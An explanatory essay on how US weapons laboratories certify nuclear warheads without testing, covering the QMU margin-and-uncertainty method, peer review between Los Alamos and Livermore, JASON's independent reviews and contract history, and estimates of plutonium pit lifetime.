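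The experts may also be wrong about how much they know. Eardley and colleagues thought that a member of Congress should worry about this at least as much as about the physics. They gave the example of NASA, which once estimated the chance of a fatal Space Shuttle crash at one in 100,000. The actual rate has been between one and two in 100. They suggested checking the weapon designers' record in the same way, by counting the tests that gave an unexpectedly wrong yield, or a yield when there should have been none. From informal conversations with laboratory staff, they guessed that there had been about 24 such surprises in nearly 1,200 tests, or 2 percent.

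This is a useful idea, but the figure is very rough. The reviewers had not gone through the test records, and the figure would depend on what counted as a surprise, since designers in the testing years were content with predictions within 25 percent. Eardley and colleagues thought 2 percent probably overstated the risk of human error in today's stockpile, because designers had tested and analysed those weapons more carefully than earlier ones. It could also understate the risk, because a count of surprises per test is little guide to the state of a warhead decades after its last test.

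### Why adding up the uncertainties is disputed

Two teams can agree on every source of uncertainty and still get different values of U if they combine the sources differently. The detonator example added 10 volts and 5 volts, which allows for both errors being at their worst at once. Independent errors will seldom do that, so the usual method for them is to take the square root of the sum of their squares. This gives about 11 volts instead of 15 and raises the ratio from 3.3 to 4.5.

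Adding the uncertainties is more cautious, and it also makes sense when the errors might share a cause. If designers calculate both the threshold and the weapon's performance with the same computer code, one flaw in the code could make both estimates too optimistic, and the ratio of 4.5 would be too high.

The laboratories treated the individual figures as outer limits, so the true value should lie inside them. The National Academies committee reported an objection that extreme values might be possible, and noted that it could be hard to prove the limits covered everything. Another approach is to state U in standard deviations, the usual statistical measure of spread. If the errors follow a bell curve, the true threshold has about a 16 percent chance of being more than one standard deviation above the best estimate, and about a 2 percent chance of being more than two above.

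The committee found that the laboratories had no common rule on whether U meant one standard deviation or two. That choice alone could halve the ratio, without any new information about the weapon. In the invented example, if the first team's U of 2 is one standard deviation, then U at two standard deviations is 4, and the ratio falls from 2.0 to 1.0.

The committee also considered proposals to drop M and U and instead compare the whole spread of simulated results with the threshold. This avoids some of the problems of definition, but analysts still have to choose which inputs to vary and by how much. In the work the committee saw, analysts had treated every value within a chosen range as equally likely. Varying more inputs would almost certainly have widened the spread. Where the uncertainty comes from ignorance, analysts may be unable to say honestly how likely each value is, and can at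 most set limits on the values.

### What the reviewers found

The JASON group studied QMU in the summer of 2004 and heard detailed briefings on several weapons. Eardley and colleagues judged the method "highly promising" but unfinished. For most of the possible failures the laboratories had identified, the ratio was between 2 and 10. At least one component in one weapon had an unsatisfactory ratio, and the laboratory responded with a design change that would greatly increase it, with a small and acceptable decrease elsewhere. The laboratory had therefore used QMU to direct effort to a weak point, not just to put numbers on decisions managers had already made.

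But people at the laboratories disagreed about what QMU was. Managers tended to see it as a way to set priorities. Some scientists thought statistics was fundamental to it, and others did not. Some senior designers worried that younger colleagues would rely on simulations and neglect the old test data, while some younger designers feared an endless search for numerical answers to "ill-posed questions". Eardley and colleagues wanted the heads of the weapons programmes at Los Alamos and Livermore to write an authoritative definition.

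A GAO audit published in February 2006 examined these differences more closely. For the W80 cruise missile warhead, Livermore had listed the ways the weapon might fail and calculated a single ratio for an important one, that the primary would not give enough yield to drive the second stage. Its officials admitted they had limited scientific support for how they had combined the uncertainties. Los Alamos, working on the W76 submarine warhead, organised its analysis around gates and preferred not to calculate a single ratio for each, partly because such a ratio might lead the Defense Department to think the method was more formal than it was.

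Sandia had little part in developing the common method. Its officials told the auditors that the two design laboratories had left Sandia out, while Livermore's officials said Sandia had chosen not to take part. Officials at the design laboratories also said that Sandia could test its parts hundreds of times and so did not "do" QMU. Sandia's officials replied that they had long used their own version. They said they could not afford enough tests to rely on statistics alone, and could not test their components under the conditions of a nuclear explosion.

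GAO recommended that all three laboratories reconcile their differences over QMU and write down an agreed technical description of it. The NNSA objected that they already had a "common enough" agreement. It added that scientists trust a result when several groups reach it by different methods, and that this was why the country kept two design laboratories. That is a good reason for Los Alamos and Livermore to use different codes, but not different definitions. If they define the ratio differently, the fact that both get a ratio of 2 is not evidence that either is right.

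The audit also found little basis for the NNSA's statement that, by the end of fiscal year 2004, it had done 10 percent of the work of developing and implementing QMU. An official responsible for part of the work told the auditors that such percentages were not very meaningful and that he had no specific criteria for measuring them.

In 2006 Congress asked the National Academies to study QMU, partly because the NNSA planned to use it to help certify a new design, the Reliable Replacement Warhead, without a nuclear test. The committee visited all three laboratories in 2007 and had access to classified material. It found QMU "sound and valuable", but stressed that nobody could reduce it to a set of formulas or judge a weapon from a few ratios. The laboratories had not finished identifying the gates, and they still depended on experienced designers to estimate the uncertainties.

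The National Academies committee was most critical of how the laboratories arrived at U. The laboratories put much of their effort into varying the inputs to their codes and measuring how much the results changed. This captures uncertainty about the inputs, but not errors in the code or physical processes the code leaves out. The committee said the codes left out some processes that scientists recognised as potentially important. The codes also contained four adjustable numbers, known as "knobs", which designers set to match past tests. These stood in for the largest gap in scientific understanding of the explosion.

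Comparing simulations with old nuclear tests can expose some of these errors, but the laboratories did not separately measure the errors that come from solving the equations approximately. They might therefore mistake a numerical error for an error in the physics when a simulation disagreed with a test. They also could not tell, even from good agreement with past tests, how accurate the code would be for a weapon in an untested condition.

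Reviewers disagreed about how much to worry about failures that nobody had thought of. Eardley and colleagues said that such "unknown unknowns" should not hold up the work, because anyone could use them to reject every alternative to nuclear testing. They thought the designers collectively had a qualitative understanding of nearly everything in weapon design. Goodwin and Juzaitis, however, expected a major "surprise" in the stockpile every few years, and recommended peer review, outside panels and red teams that could begin their own investigations. The red teams that later served the laboratory directors fell short of this recommendation because they could not run experiments.

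The laboratories also had no way to combine the ratios into a probability that the whole weapon would work. A group of NNSA science advisers had complained about this in 2004, and Los Alamos and Livermore replied that they did not attempt it. The NNSA later explained that a large margin at one point generally could not make up for a small one elsewhere, just as a strong spark cannot help an engine that has no fuel. But the gates are not entirely separate, because a weapon that barely gets through one may reach the next in a worse state. Several acceptable ratios therefore do not guarantee that the weapon as a whole is acceptable.

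### Practice since the reviews

Sandia put its own approach in writing seven months after the GAO audit, in a white paper by Pilch, Trucano and Helton (2006), *Ideas Underlying Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)*. *Toward a More Rigorous Application of Margins and Uncertainties* (Diegert, Klenke and colleagues, 2007) then set out the framework Sandia was using to define QMU for its own weapons work. Among specialists in probability, Helton describes QMU as a use of risk assessment methods in *Quantification of margins and uncertainties*. Wallstrom's *Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties* offers a probabilistic framework from Los Alamos, where officials had once been wary of making the method look too formal.

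Congress refused to fund the Reliable Replacement Warhead in fiscal year 2008 and instead provided $15 million for research into "significant systemic gaps" in how the NNSA certified weapons. The laboratories therefore did not have to show that they could use QMU to certify a new warhead that nobody had exploded, which would have been the method's hardest test.

The laboratories have made progress on the physics behind U. In 2005 JASON wanted them to reduce the uncertainty in one of the main adjustable numbers to less than about 5 percent, and by Miller's account designers have since been able to replace some of these numbers. The vocabulary is also still in use. JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) defines a pit's lifetime by the point at which ageing causes an unacceptable loss of margin.

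### What a number adds to a secret review

When a designer says only that a warhead will work, a critic can challenge little except the designer's judgement. Once the designer has written down M and U, a cleared critic can ask why U is 2 and not 3.5, trace the answer to a measurement or an assumption, and propose an experiment. The rival design laboratory can repeat the calculation with its own codes. This is an improvement on unexplained confidence, even if both laboratories' numbers rest heavily on judgement.

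The ratios can also draw critics away from where they are most needed, because managers give more attention to items with low ratios. If a team has underestimated U, the ratio will be too high and the item will look safe, so fewer people will examine it. Eardley and colleagues saw the danger of following the numbers too closely. They wanted the laboratories to continue some work even on parts that seemed reliable, and to keep enough duplicate expertise for full peer review.

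Officials who have clearances but cannot repeat the calculations can still get some use from the ratio, provided the laboratory calculates it the same way each year. The National Academies committee thought the ratio was most useful for tracking changes over time. Designers can tell when to replace a warhead's gas bottle, for instance, by watching the ratio fall as the gas ages.

People without a clearance would learn much less from the ratios, even if the laboratories published them. A reader who saw only "2.0" could not tell whether U was an outer limit or one standard deviation, whether the analysts had added the uncertainties or combined them another way, or what they had left out. The decimal point might also make the judgement look firmer than it was. Publishing U as well would help only a little, because disputes are usually about how the analysts arrived at U, and that explanation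 is classified.

The designers' record of surprises might be more useful to the public. Eardley and colleagues proposed that a historian who was neither a weapon designer nor an NNSA employee should carefully count the surprises in the tests and publish the rate. The historian would need access to secret records, and readers would have to trust the count, but they would no longer have to rely on the experts to report how often they had been wrong.

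## From 1996: rival laboratories as reviewers without tests

QMU gave critics of a warhead definite figures to dispute, but the critics best able to dispute them worked at the rival design laboratory. After nuclear testing ended, the government and the laboratories tried several ways of using rival laboratories as reviewers.

### Two teams, one warhead

The reviews began with the W76, a Los Alamos warhead for submarine missiles and the most numerous in the stockpile. In 1996 and 1997, two teams separately examined whether it still met its military requirements, an exercise called dual revalidation. One team came from Los Alamos and Sandia's Albuquerque site, the other from Livermore and the neighboring Sandia site. According to the National Academies committee that studied peer review in 2015, each team had to study the design, the old nuclear tests and the surveillance history in depth.

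This is more demanding than reading a colleague's report. Someone who reviews a finished analysis tends to follow its author's reasoning, including the author's choice of what to leave out. A team that starts from the original records must make those choices itself and may make them differently. The separation was incomplete, though. Sandia had a systems team on each side, but both relied mainly on Albuquerque for component specialists, so a mistaken belief among those specialists could have misled both teams.

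The laboratories replaced dual revalidation with smaller, less formal reviews, which people thought less cumbersome. The change is understandable, since the exercise had tied up two full teams on a single warhead type and experienced designers were scarce. Dual revalidation still influenced later life-extension programmes, in which the laboratories replace ageing parts so that a warhead can stay in service. Under rules that the NNSA formalised in 2004, each programme needs a review team that draws on the other design laboratory and the Defense Department. The reviewers and the designers plan the reviews together, which is practical but gives the designers some say over what their critics will look at.

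In 2001 the government gave Livermore the job of refurbishing the nuclear explosive package of the W80 cruise missile warhead, which Los Alamos had designed. No laboratory had taken over the continuing evaluation of a rival's weapon before. Livermore's staff had to review the whole design as they planned the work, and build a computer model that could reproduce the warhead's test history. Los Alamos then reviewed this work several times before Livermore took over responsibility for the package.

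The transfer gave both sides a good reason to examine the warhead closely. Livermore would have to answer for any fault it overlooked, and the Los Alamos reviewers knew the weapon better than anyone. But each warhead can be transferred only once, and afterwards the new laboratory is assessing its own work.

### The dispute over the W76

Richard Morse, a physicist who helped with the W76 assessment after returning to Los Alamos in 1996, thought the warhead would probably fail. He had once directed work on advanced bomb concepts at the laboratory, before leaving for the University of Arizona in 1976. In the New York Times article *A Fierce Debate on Atom Bombs From Cold War*, Broad (2005) reported Morse's argument that a basic design flaw could make the warhead explode with far less force than intended.

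Morse told Broad that he was soon "disinvited" from the evaluation, and he moved to Sandia. Everet Beckner, who was in charge of the arsenal at the NNSA, said the joint review had found that the W76 "looks like a pretty good weapon". Broad does not give the laboratory's explanation for Morse's departure from the review. An outsider can't tell whether his colleagues thought they had answered him or wanted to be rid of a persistent critic.

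Morse tried again in 2003, when the government was preparing to refurbish the warhead. In March 2004 he led four critics at a secret meeting with laboratory and federal officials at Los Alamos. He called it "a verbal mud-wrestling match" and complained that the officials were not candid. Beckner said the meeting and later analyses had left him with "high confidence" in the warhead's design and construction.

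That July, New Mexico newspapers began reporting the dispute. Days later the director of Los Alamos scheduled a secret symposium on the relevant physics. The publicity may have prompted the symposium, but the timing alone is weak evidence. The reporting, much of it by John Fleck of the Albuquerque Journal, also drew two letters. Arms Control Wonk's *W-76, Nuclear Testing and the Reliable Replacement Warhead Program* (2005) notes that one defended the warhead and that Morse wrote the other. Readers without a clearance could not judge between them.

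Officials' best public answer was that the W76 had a history of successful explosions at the Nevada Test Site. This is strong evidence against a flaw that would spoil every warhead, but weaker evidence against the flaw Morse suspected. He thought extremely small variations could start the trouble, and these might differ between the tested warheads and those in the submarines.

The government kept the design. The directors of Sandia and Los Alamos certified the refurbished version, the W76-1, and Sandia LabNews reported that the Los Alamos director also signed a letter certifying its yield. The National Academies committee described the programme as largely rebuilding the original nuclear package, with some changes of materials where necessary. So the officials seem to have rejected Morse's objection rather than changed the design to address it.

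They then had trouble with production. The NNSA announced in February 2009 that the Navy had accepted the first refurbished warhead. But that May, *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters* in the Los Angeles Times cited an engineer at the Pantex plant who said the warhead was still there, in pieces. The newspaper linked the delay to the retirement of Cold War scientists and engineers, a different problem from the one Morse alleged. If the engineer was right, outsiders still had a reason to be wary of official assurances about the W76.

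Morse got further than Roy Woodruff had with his corrections about the X-ray laser, because Morse put his case in person to the official responsible for the stockpile. But the people who decided whether he was right were also responsible for the weapon. Livermore's team was the obvious independent judge, because it had studied the same warhead. Broad reports only Beckner's summary of the joint review, so the Livermore team's view of the argument is unclear.

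### The Reliable Replacement Warhead

In November 2004 Congress approved a small sum for the Reliable Replacement Warhead, a programme to design warheads that would be safer, more reliable and easier to manufacture. The laboratories had to be able to certify them without a nuclear test. A panel of the science association AAAS (2007) reported that the laboratories worried it might be hard, without testing, to maintain confidence in the existing warheads as they aged and changed.

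Los Alamos and Livermore each produced a design, working with their usual Sandia partners. Each team then criticised the other's design at a large meeting, in front of managers and staff from the NNSA and the Defense Department. The criticism helped improve both designs substantially. But it also left "deep-seated negative feelings" at the two laboratories and a mistrust of the NNSA that the National Academies committee still found about a decade later.

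The committee thought the scientists had raised their criticisms in the wrong forum and too early. They had not had a chance to review one another's ideas privately and deal with the objections before officials and future customers heard them. A designer who learns of a mistake from a rival in private can fix it. At this meeting, revealing a mistake could influence the officials choosing a winner, so the critic had a reason to make it sound serious and the designer had a reason to deny it.

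For future competitions, the committee recommended that the NNSA write down the requirements and selection criteria before work starts, and let the rival scientists settle technical criticisms before a formal presentation. This seems sensible, but if the rivals settle everything privately, officials may never hear about a serious disagreement that one side gave up on. The committee did not discuss this drawback.

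Livermore won in March 2007. According to a press report reposted on the blog LANL: The Corporate Story (2007), officials preferred its design partly because it was closer to designs that had been tested, so they were more confident that the laboratory could certify it without a new nuclear test. Los Alamos was to review Livermore's further work.

JASON also reviewed the winning design. FAS's *Reliable Replacement Warhead Is a Symptom, Not the Solution*, a comment on the unclassified summary, explains that earlier nuclear tests had covered the nuclear components, but that JASON did not think the laboratories could yet certify the whole design without a test. JASON wanted more calculations and experiments, and a better understanding of the features meant to prevent accidents and unauthorised use. The writer opposed the programme but noted that JASON had not called the warhead unworkable. The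 summary did not specify how much confidence would have been enough. Someone who is 90 percent sure of a design could fairly call that high confidence and still refuse to let it replace an old warhead believed to be 98 or 99 percent reliable.

Congress cancelled the programme before anyone built a prototype, so the designers never learned whether a factory could make either design, and the losing team never learned whether its criticisms of the winner were right.

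### Reviews with no winner

In 2008 the directors of the two design laboratories and the NNSA set up a quieter arrangement, the Independent Nuclear Weapons Assessment Process (INWAP). Each laboratory assesses the other's warheads every year and reports to the director who has to sign for them. Congress authorised teams for this work in the defence act for fiscal year 2010 and called them "dual validation teams", a name similar to that of the exercise the laboratories had dropped.

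The director responsible for a warhead first specifies which questions about its safety, reliability and effectiveness the other laboratory should examine. The reviewing team builds its own computer model of the warhead, checks it against the test history, and then uses its own codes to simulate how the weapon would perform against its requirements. The statute, published on govinfo, gives the teams access to all surveillance and underground test data and lets them do independent experiments, which the directors' red teams could not do in 2007.

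Shalles describes how four Livermore teams assess the Los Alamos weapons, with one team each for the B61 bomb and the W76, W78 and W88 warheads. In April, each team gives preliminary results to the Los Alamos staff who work on its weapon. It gives them to the deputy director for weapons in July and briefs the director in August. The director also hears the Los Alamos designers' response and uses both in the annual assessment letter, which must summarize the Livermore teams' findings. The director signs the letter by the end of September, before the teams deliver their full written reports in December.

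This order avoids the mistake of the Reliable Replacement Warhead meeting. The staff who know the weapon hear the criticism first and have four months to answer it before their director hears it. The National Academies committee thought the low stakes also helped. The results are for the director's use and no funding depends on them, so neither laboratory wins or loses and the technical discussion is more likely to be constructive. Several current and former directors told the committee that this was an important reason for INWAP's success. The reviewers also learn about a weapon they did not design, so both laboratories are ready to help if something goes wrong with it.

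Low stakes could also make reviewers too gentle. Each laboratory reviews and is reviewed every year, so a team that embarrasses another laboratory can expect similar treatment in return. There is no public evidence that this has made reviewers go easy, and George Miller's memories of such reviews suggest it has not. But the findings are secret, so an outsider could not tell whether two laboratories had agreed to go easy on each other or had both done good work.

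### The 2015 study

The National Academies study gives the fullest public account of these arrangements. A committee of 14 began work in June 2014, visited the three laboratories that autumn, and published its report in October 2015. Its count of about 800 reviews a year at each laboratory, half of them internal, came from the laboratories' own estimates. At Los Alamos and Livermore, about half of the remaining reviews included participants from elsewhere in the weapons complex, and the rest brought in experts from outside it.

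These numbers are approximate because the laboratories counted differently, and only two of the three included work on foreign weapons. More importantly, the number of reviews is a poor measure of their quality. It covers everything from a check on one component to the assessment of a whole warhead, and the committee warned that reviews take time staff could spend on research.

The committee judged peer review at the laboratories to be healthy. But it found that, apart from the major reviews for the annual assessment and for life extension, Los Alamos and Livermore had no written guidance on when a review was necessary, who should take part, or what to do about the findings. This matters because a manager who can decide whether to hold a review can avoid an awkward one. Sandia had detailed written rules, which it finalised in the month the committee visited, but it seldom used the outside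 experts that the rules called for.

The committee's examples show what different reviewers are good at. Los Alamos and Livermore had long disagreed about the equation of state of plutonium, which describes how the metal responds to pressure and temperature, and they had approached it in fundamentally different ways. By examining where each approach did and did not fit the data, they resolved some of the disagreements and reduced the uncertainty in their simulations. Only another weapons laboratory could have provided that comparison.

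People outside the rivalry contributed to other cases, such as the British reviewer who found the mathematical error at Sandia. Someone who had worked on nuclear fuel but never on weapons suggested a better way to study how plutonium ages, and both design laboratories adopted it. Review teams looking for savings on the B61-12 bomb found a way to reuse some components that saved over $1 billion.

A less flattering example came up after a presentation about an igniter for the B61's spin rocket motor. A review had raised a concern, but its results weren't solid enough to persuade the production team to pay for a full solution. A more rigorous review would probably have led to a better repair. So reviewers can spot a problem and still not get it fully fixed because they haven't done enough work to prove it.

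All these examples came from the laboratories, as did most of the committee's information, and the published account leaves out at least one dispute. Its description of the W76 review presents dual revalidation as a useful model and doesn't mention that anyone objected, though the committee may have had good classified reasons to disregard Morse's objection.

### Objections to the study

The committee was much less satisfied with design competition. The laboratories had held no full competition since 1992, and the committee expected that within about a decade no staff would have hands-on experience of designing or testing a nuclear package. It recommended a new competition perhaps every five years, in which a few dozen staff would design and build a prototype that would never enter the stockpile, and test it without a nuclear explosion.

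This recommendation also affects peer review, since a peer is someone who could have done the work. If nobody at either laboratory has taken a nuclear package from an idea to a finished object, reviewers can still check one another's calculations but will have less experience of what goes wrong between calculation and manufacture.

The House Armed Services Committee discussed the study in January 2016, and two physicists sent written objections. Schwitters (2016), in *Comments on Peer Review and Design Competition*, broadly supported the findings on peer review and strongly endorsed keeping independent design teams at both laboratories. But he called the prototype proposal "so vague and poorly supported that it cannot be analyzed in a serious way". He pointed out that the study committee had not explained how a competition would work or how anyone would pick a winner. It also had not compared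 the cost and effectiveness of other methods of review, although Congress had asked it to.

The other critic was Richard Garwin, who had helped design the first hydrogen bomb. *Physicists Present Divergent Views on Need for Nuclear Weapon Design Competitions* (Ambrose, 2016) reports that Garwin agreed competitions could refresh designers' skills but, like Schwitters, wanted more detail. He suggested that designers could also practise on the laboratories' work against proliferation and nuclear terrorism.

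At the hearing, Paul Peercy, a co-chair of the study, defended prototypes by pointing out that the two laboratories' models sometimes produce different results and somebody has to find out which is right. Representative Jim Cooper raised the difficulty with prototypes when he asked, "How do you make it real without it being real?" A prototype could settle some disagreements, such as whether a plant can make a part or how the explosives compress a substitute for plutonium, but not those about the nuclear explosion itself.

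Cooper also asked about the committee's independence. The House Armed Services Committee's record, *National Academies Study on Peer Review and Design Competition* (2016), shows that all 14 members of the study committee agreed with the report, but some of the report's nine outside reviewers did not fully support its conclusions. The co-chairs said they had accommodated the reviewers' comments, which the National Academies keep confidential. When Cooper asked in writing whether any committee member had a current contract with either design laboratory, the co-chairs described the National Academies' vetting process and did not answer yes or no. Their response is not evidence of a conflict of interest, but a direct answer would have been more useful to readers who had to take the committee's word for what it had seen.

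A harsher critic, writing on the blog LANL: The Back Story, accused the committee of "unwarranted enthusiasm for nuclear weapons" and wondered whether the NNSA, which sponsored the study, had given it private instructions. The critic offered no evidence for this, but complained more reasonably that Congress had asked how the laboratories were practising review and competition, but the committee also recommended designing new weapons, which is partly a political question.

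### After the recommendations

Congress was already doing something close to what the committee recommended. The defence act for fiscal year 2016 created the Stockpile Responsiveness Program to exercise all the skills needed to design, build and deploy a nuclear weapon. Peercy told the hearing that the programme fitted the recommendation well and went further, because it included flight tests. By 2020 the head of Strategic Command had to comment on the programme in the annual assessment letter.

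It does not seem to have removed the worry about experience. In October 2025 the National Institute for Public Policy (2025), a think tank, was still calling for more experimental work so that inexperienced designers could explore new concepts and develop their judgement. Ten years earlier, the committee had predicted that the last people with hands-on experience would be gone in about a decade.

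INWAP has continued, and the law still provides for it. The current provision, which Counsel Stack reproduces, also requires the red teams to challenge the results of these independent assessments. It is harder to tell from outside whether Los Alamos and Livermore wrote the short guidance the committee wanted.

Sandia National Laboratories' *Review shows B61-12 Life Extension Program work can move forward confidently* describes a review team of about ten weapons experts as independent. The team was separate from the people who had designed and tested the bomb, but all its members worked at Sandia. Such a team can catch a designer's mistake, but is less likely to question a method that everyone at Sandia uses.

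### When both laboratories make the same mistake

Los Alamos and Livermore have a similar problem. By 2015 many staff and managers were moving between the two, and the Energy Department was encouraging the laboratories to share computer codes and methods of analysis. Sharing saves money and makes cooperation easier, but it also makes both laboratories more likely to miss the same error.

In a hypothetical example, each laboratory's team misses a certain kind of error 40 percent of the time. If the teams' misses are independent, both miss the error in 16 percent of cases (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16).

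Now suppose that half of each team's misses have a common cause, such as a faulty routine that one laboratory copied from the other's code. The common cause makes both teams miss the error in 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, or 20 percent of cases. Each team also misses another 20 percent for reasons of its own, and these separate misses coincide in about 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4 percent. Together that makes 24 percent, half as many again as before, although neither team has become any worse at its job. (The sum is slightly simplified. Counting the separate misses only among the cases that the common cause leaves over gives 25 percent.)

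Adding a third team that uses the same routine would help very little. All three would still miss the 20 percent, and their separate misses would add less than 1 percent, for a total of about 21 percent. Adding an outsider who misses the error 70 percent of the time, but for entirely different reasons, would help more. The two laboratories and the outsider would all miss it in 0.24 × 0.7, or about 17 percent of cases. This may help explain the British reviewer's success at Sandia.

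Nobody knows what share of the laboratories' misses has a common cause, but some common causes are unavoidable. Both laboratories must rely on the same archive of nuclear tests, so a faulty measurement from 1975 could mislead them both. Even successful review can make them more alike. When they resolve a disagreement about plutonium, both gain if the agreed answer is right, but if it is wrong, there may no longer be a rival model to reveal the mistake.

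The National Academies committee recommended that the two laboratories keep using different approaches, and left it to the directors to watch who sat on review panels. Cooper asked whether it would matter if the boards that oversee Los Alamos and Livermore had identical members. The co-chairs replied that it would not, as long as each director was vigilant. That is a lot to ask of a director, who may not know which habits or pieces of code the two staffs share, and who answers to the board.

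More outside reviewers would help, but they need clearances and time to learn the subject, and they are not always as independent as they look. Britain built a variant of the W76 for its own submarines, so British reviewers of that warhead might share some of the American designers' assumptions.

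## 1960 to 2026: JASON and the age of plutonium

By 2007 JASON had advised the government on the nuclear test ban, QMU and the Reliable Replacement Warhead. Its members earn their living at universities, so they share fewer habits with weapon designers than designers at the two design laboratories share with each other.

Over twenty years, JASON has three times reviewed the evidence on how long a plutonium pit lasts. The public has eventually been able to read at least a summary of each answer. The answers matter because the NNSA has cited ageing as a reason to make new pits, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

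### How JASON works

About 20 atomic physicists, most of them theorists, founded JASON in January 1960 to advise the government on nuclear matters after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. Finkbeiner explains in *JASON past, present, and future* (2011) that the name comes from the Greek myth and is not an acronym. JASON's own management, not an agency, invites the members, who can stay as long as they like unless it asks them to quit. In 2011, the biochemist Gerald Joyce was about to become head of the group after 14 years as a member, and more than half the members had belonged longer.

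The government paid JASON members $850 a day in 2004, a tenth of what they could have earned consulting for industry. Their main salaries came from elsewhere. In 2002 they were all tenured professors, according to Physics Today's *JASON Back in Business with New Defense Contract* (2002). A professor who annoys an agency may lose some summer income, which is a smaller risk than that of a weapon designer, who may lose a career by annoying a laboratory director.

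JASON members meet for six weeks each summer in La Jolla, California, to work on questions from government agencies. They want specific, technical questions and stay out of policy. Between half and three-quarters of their studies are secret. Much of the value comes from long arguments between people from different fields, but the time this takes is hard on members who need their summers for research. Some attend only four days a week or skip a year.

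Finkbeiner contrasts JASON with the Defense Department's other scientific advisers, whom the department chooses and who often come from the defence industry. Those advisers may be too polite to reject a failing technology and may recommend more research instead. One sponsor said giving an unworkable technology to JASON was "like throwing raw meat to a lion". The Pentagon once cancelled an electric gun for the Army after JASON found that nobody could make it small enough to fit on a tank.

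That is one of the few examples anyone will discuss. JASON doesn't formally track what becomes of its studies, and sponsors prefer to talk about its influence in general terms. Its reputation for bluntness therefore rests largely on the word of its members and of customers who keep coming back. They may well be right, but an outsider can't count how many bad programmes JASON stopped or let through.

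MITRE, a non-profit company, handles JASON's money, offices and secret documents under a Pentagon contract. An official quoted by Aftergood (2019), in *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel*, explained that the contract was a framework under which any agency could order a study. JASON therefore had many customers, but they all depended on a contract that the Pentagon could cancel.

The agency that orders a study can also decide who sees it. The Department of Agriculture refused to release an unclassified 2016 JASON report on how to evaluate crop production. Its lawyers said the report was part of the government's internal deliberations, so the public had no right to it.

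### Two lost contracts

Late in 2001 DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that then held JASON's contract, told the group to admit two Silicon Valley executives and an engineer. JASON refused because it decided that the three did not meet its standards. DARPA then cancelled the contract, which accounted for about $1.5 million of JASON's expected $3.5 million annual budget. According to Physics Today's *JASON Courts New Sponsor after DARPA Cancels Contract* (2002), a DARPA spokesperson said JASON had too many physicists and could not adjust to the world after the Cold War. JASON member Roy Schwitters called this "nonsense". Several members suspected that DARPA wanted some control over the group's agenda.

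DARPA had a point about the membership. People tend to choose colleagues like themselves, and even in 2011 half of JASON's members were physicists and only a tenth were women. But JASON had already been adding biologists and computer scientists, and if DARPA could place three people on the panel, it could place more.

JASON kept its rule. In May 2002 another Pentagon office signed a $3.3 million contract with it. Friends of the group had lobbied the defence hierarchy, and Congressman Rush Holt had written to the committees that controlled the money. Finkbeiner takes JASON's willingness to walk away from its sponsor as proof of its independence. That is fair, although JASON survived only because a second sponsor was available. She wrote in 2011 that its position "now seems secure".

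Eight years later the Pentagon dropped it again. On 28 March 2019, three days before the contract expired, a contracting officer told MITRE that there would be no new one. The reason Hilton (2019) gave in *Cancelation of Solicitation number HQ0034-19-R-0011* was that the Pentagon's research office now needed only one study, so a framework contract made no economic sense. That reason covered only the office's own needs, but other agencies had also been using the contract. The office would not answer Aftergood's questions. According to a later FAS article, Mike Griffin, the under secretary in charge, refused to renew the contract, but the article doesn't explain why.

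The NNSA, which had JASON studies under way, announced a short-term contract of its own on 25 April to keep the group going, Defense News reported in *Nuclear weapons agency moves to save Jason advisory group* (2019). The contract was worth $5 million over eight months and covered three studies, according to the trade publication ExchangeMonitor. One of the three was on pit ageing, so for most of 2019 JASON was reviewing the work of the agency whose contract it depended on to continue.

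That December Congress directed the Pentagon to take JASON back, as FAS (2019) reported. The Pentagon complied but requested no money for JASON in the next budget, so the House added $3 million. By then the Energy Department, which includes the NNSA, was paying for most of JASON's work. Levinson, in *Pentagon’s Advisory Group, JASON, Survives Another Competition*, put total spending at an average of $6.6 million a year.

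JASON currently operates under a contract worth up to $47 million, which the Pentagon gave MITRE, the only bidder, in 2021. The contract covers studies of plutonium ageing, among other subjects, according to HigherGov, a website that tracks federal contracts. Agencies could place orders under it until 27 August 2026. In May the Pentagon began looking for an organisation to manage the group after that date, according to HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*. The group then had about 70 people. An order from March 2026 pays for administrative support until February 2027, so the group has some support while the Pentagon arranges the next contract.

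### 2006: more than a century for most warheads

Plutonium decays slowly, and each decay damages the surrounding metal and leaves other elements behind, including helium, which collects in tiny bubbles. The pits now in the stockpile were roughly 17 to 28 years old in 2006, and the NNSA wanted to know how they would behave at several times that age. The answer would affect how soon the country needed a factory to make replacements.

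Los Alamos and Livermore made the estimates in a joint assessment, which the NNSA asked JASON to review. Scientists from the laboratories briefed the group several times between July 2004 and June 2006, and *Pit Lifetime* (Hemley, Meiron and colleagues, 2007) gave the public a shortened account. Because the two laboratories had worked together, neither could act as the other's independent critic, which made an outside review more important than usual.

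The laboratories had used three kinds of evidence. They re-examined past nuclear tests of weapons with pits of different ages. They measured old plutonium, as well as new plutonium mixed with a much faster-decaying isotope so that it would build up many decades of damage in a few years. They then ran computer simulations in which the plutonium's properties changed with age.

Much of this was reassuring. The test records contained no evidence of ageing that would harm performance within a century. Radiation can make metals in nuclear reactors swell as holes form inside them, but nobody had seen this in the plutonium used for pits, and there were theoretical reasons to think it would not happen. The plutonium also repaired much of its own radiation damage.

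The evidence on strength was weaker. Laboratory tests that deformed plutonium slowly showed that it became stronger with age, but a warhead compresses it far faster and at enormous pressure, so it was unclear how far the results applied. JASON thought the laboratories had been cautious here, but noted that they had not yet allowed for possible larger effects in the other direction.

JASON concluded that most types of primary had "credible minimum lifetimes in excess of 100 years" as far as plutonium was concerned. For the others, the laboratories had ways of dealing with the problem. The estimates were the laboratories' own, and JASON reviewed them and found them credible, though people often describe them as JASON's. Its most urgent recommendation was peer review of the estimates for several warhead types, which it could not provide itself. The laboratories had largely finished that review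 before the public version appeared.

The word "lifetime" can also mislead. A pit does not crumble at a certain age. JASON defined its lifetime with the quantities from QMU, as the time T at which the shrinking margin meets the uncertainty:

M(T) = U(T)

In an invented example, a warhead starts with a margin of 4 and an uncertainty of 2. Ageing reduces the margin by 0.01 a year, and scientists may be wrong about that rate by 0.005 a year. If they add the uncertainties, the margin falls to the level of the total uncertainty after T years, where 4 − 0.01T = 2 + 0.005T. This gives a lifetime of about 133 years. A warhead with identical plutonium and the same uncertainties but an initial margin of 2.5 would last about 33 years.

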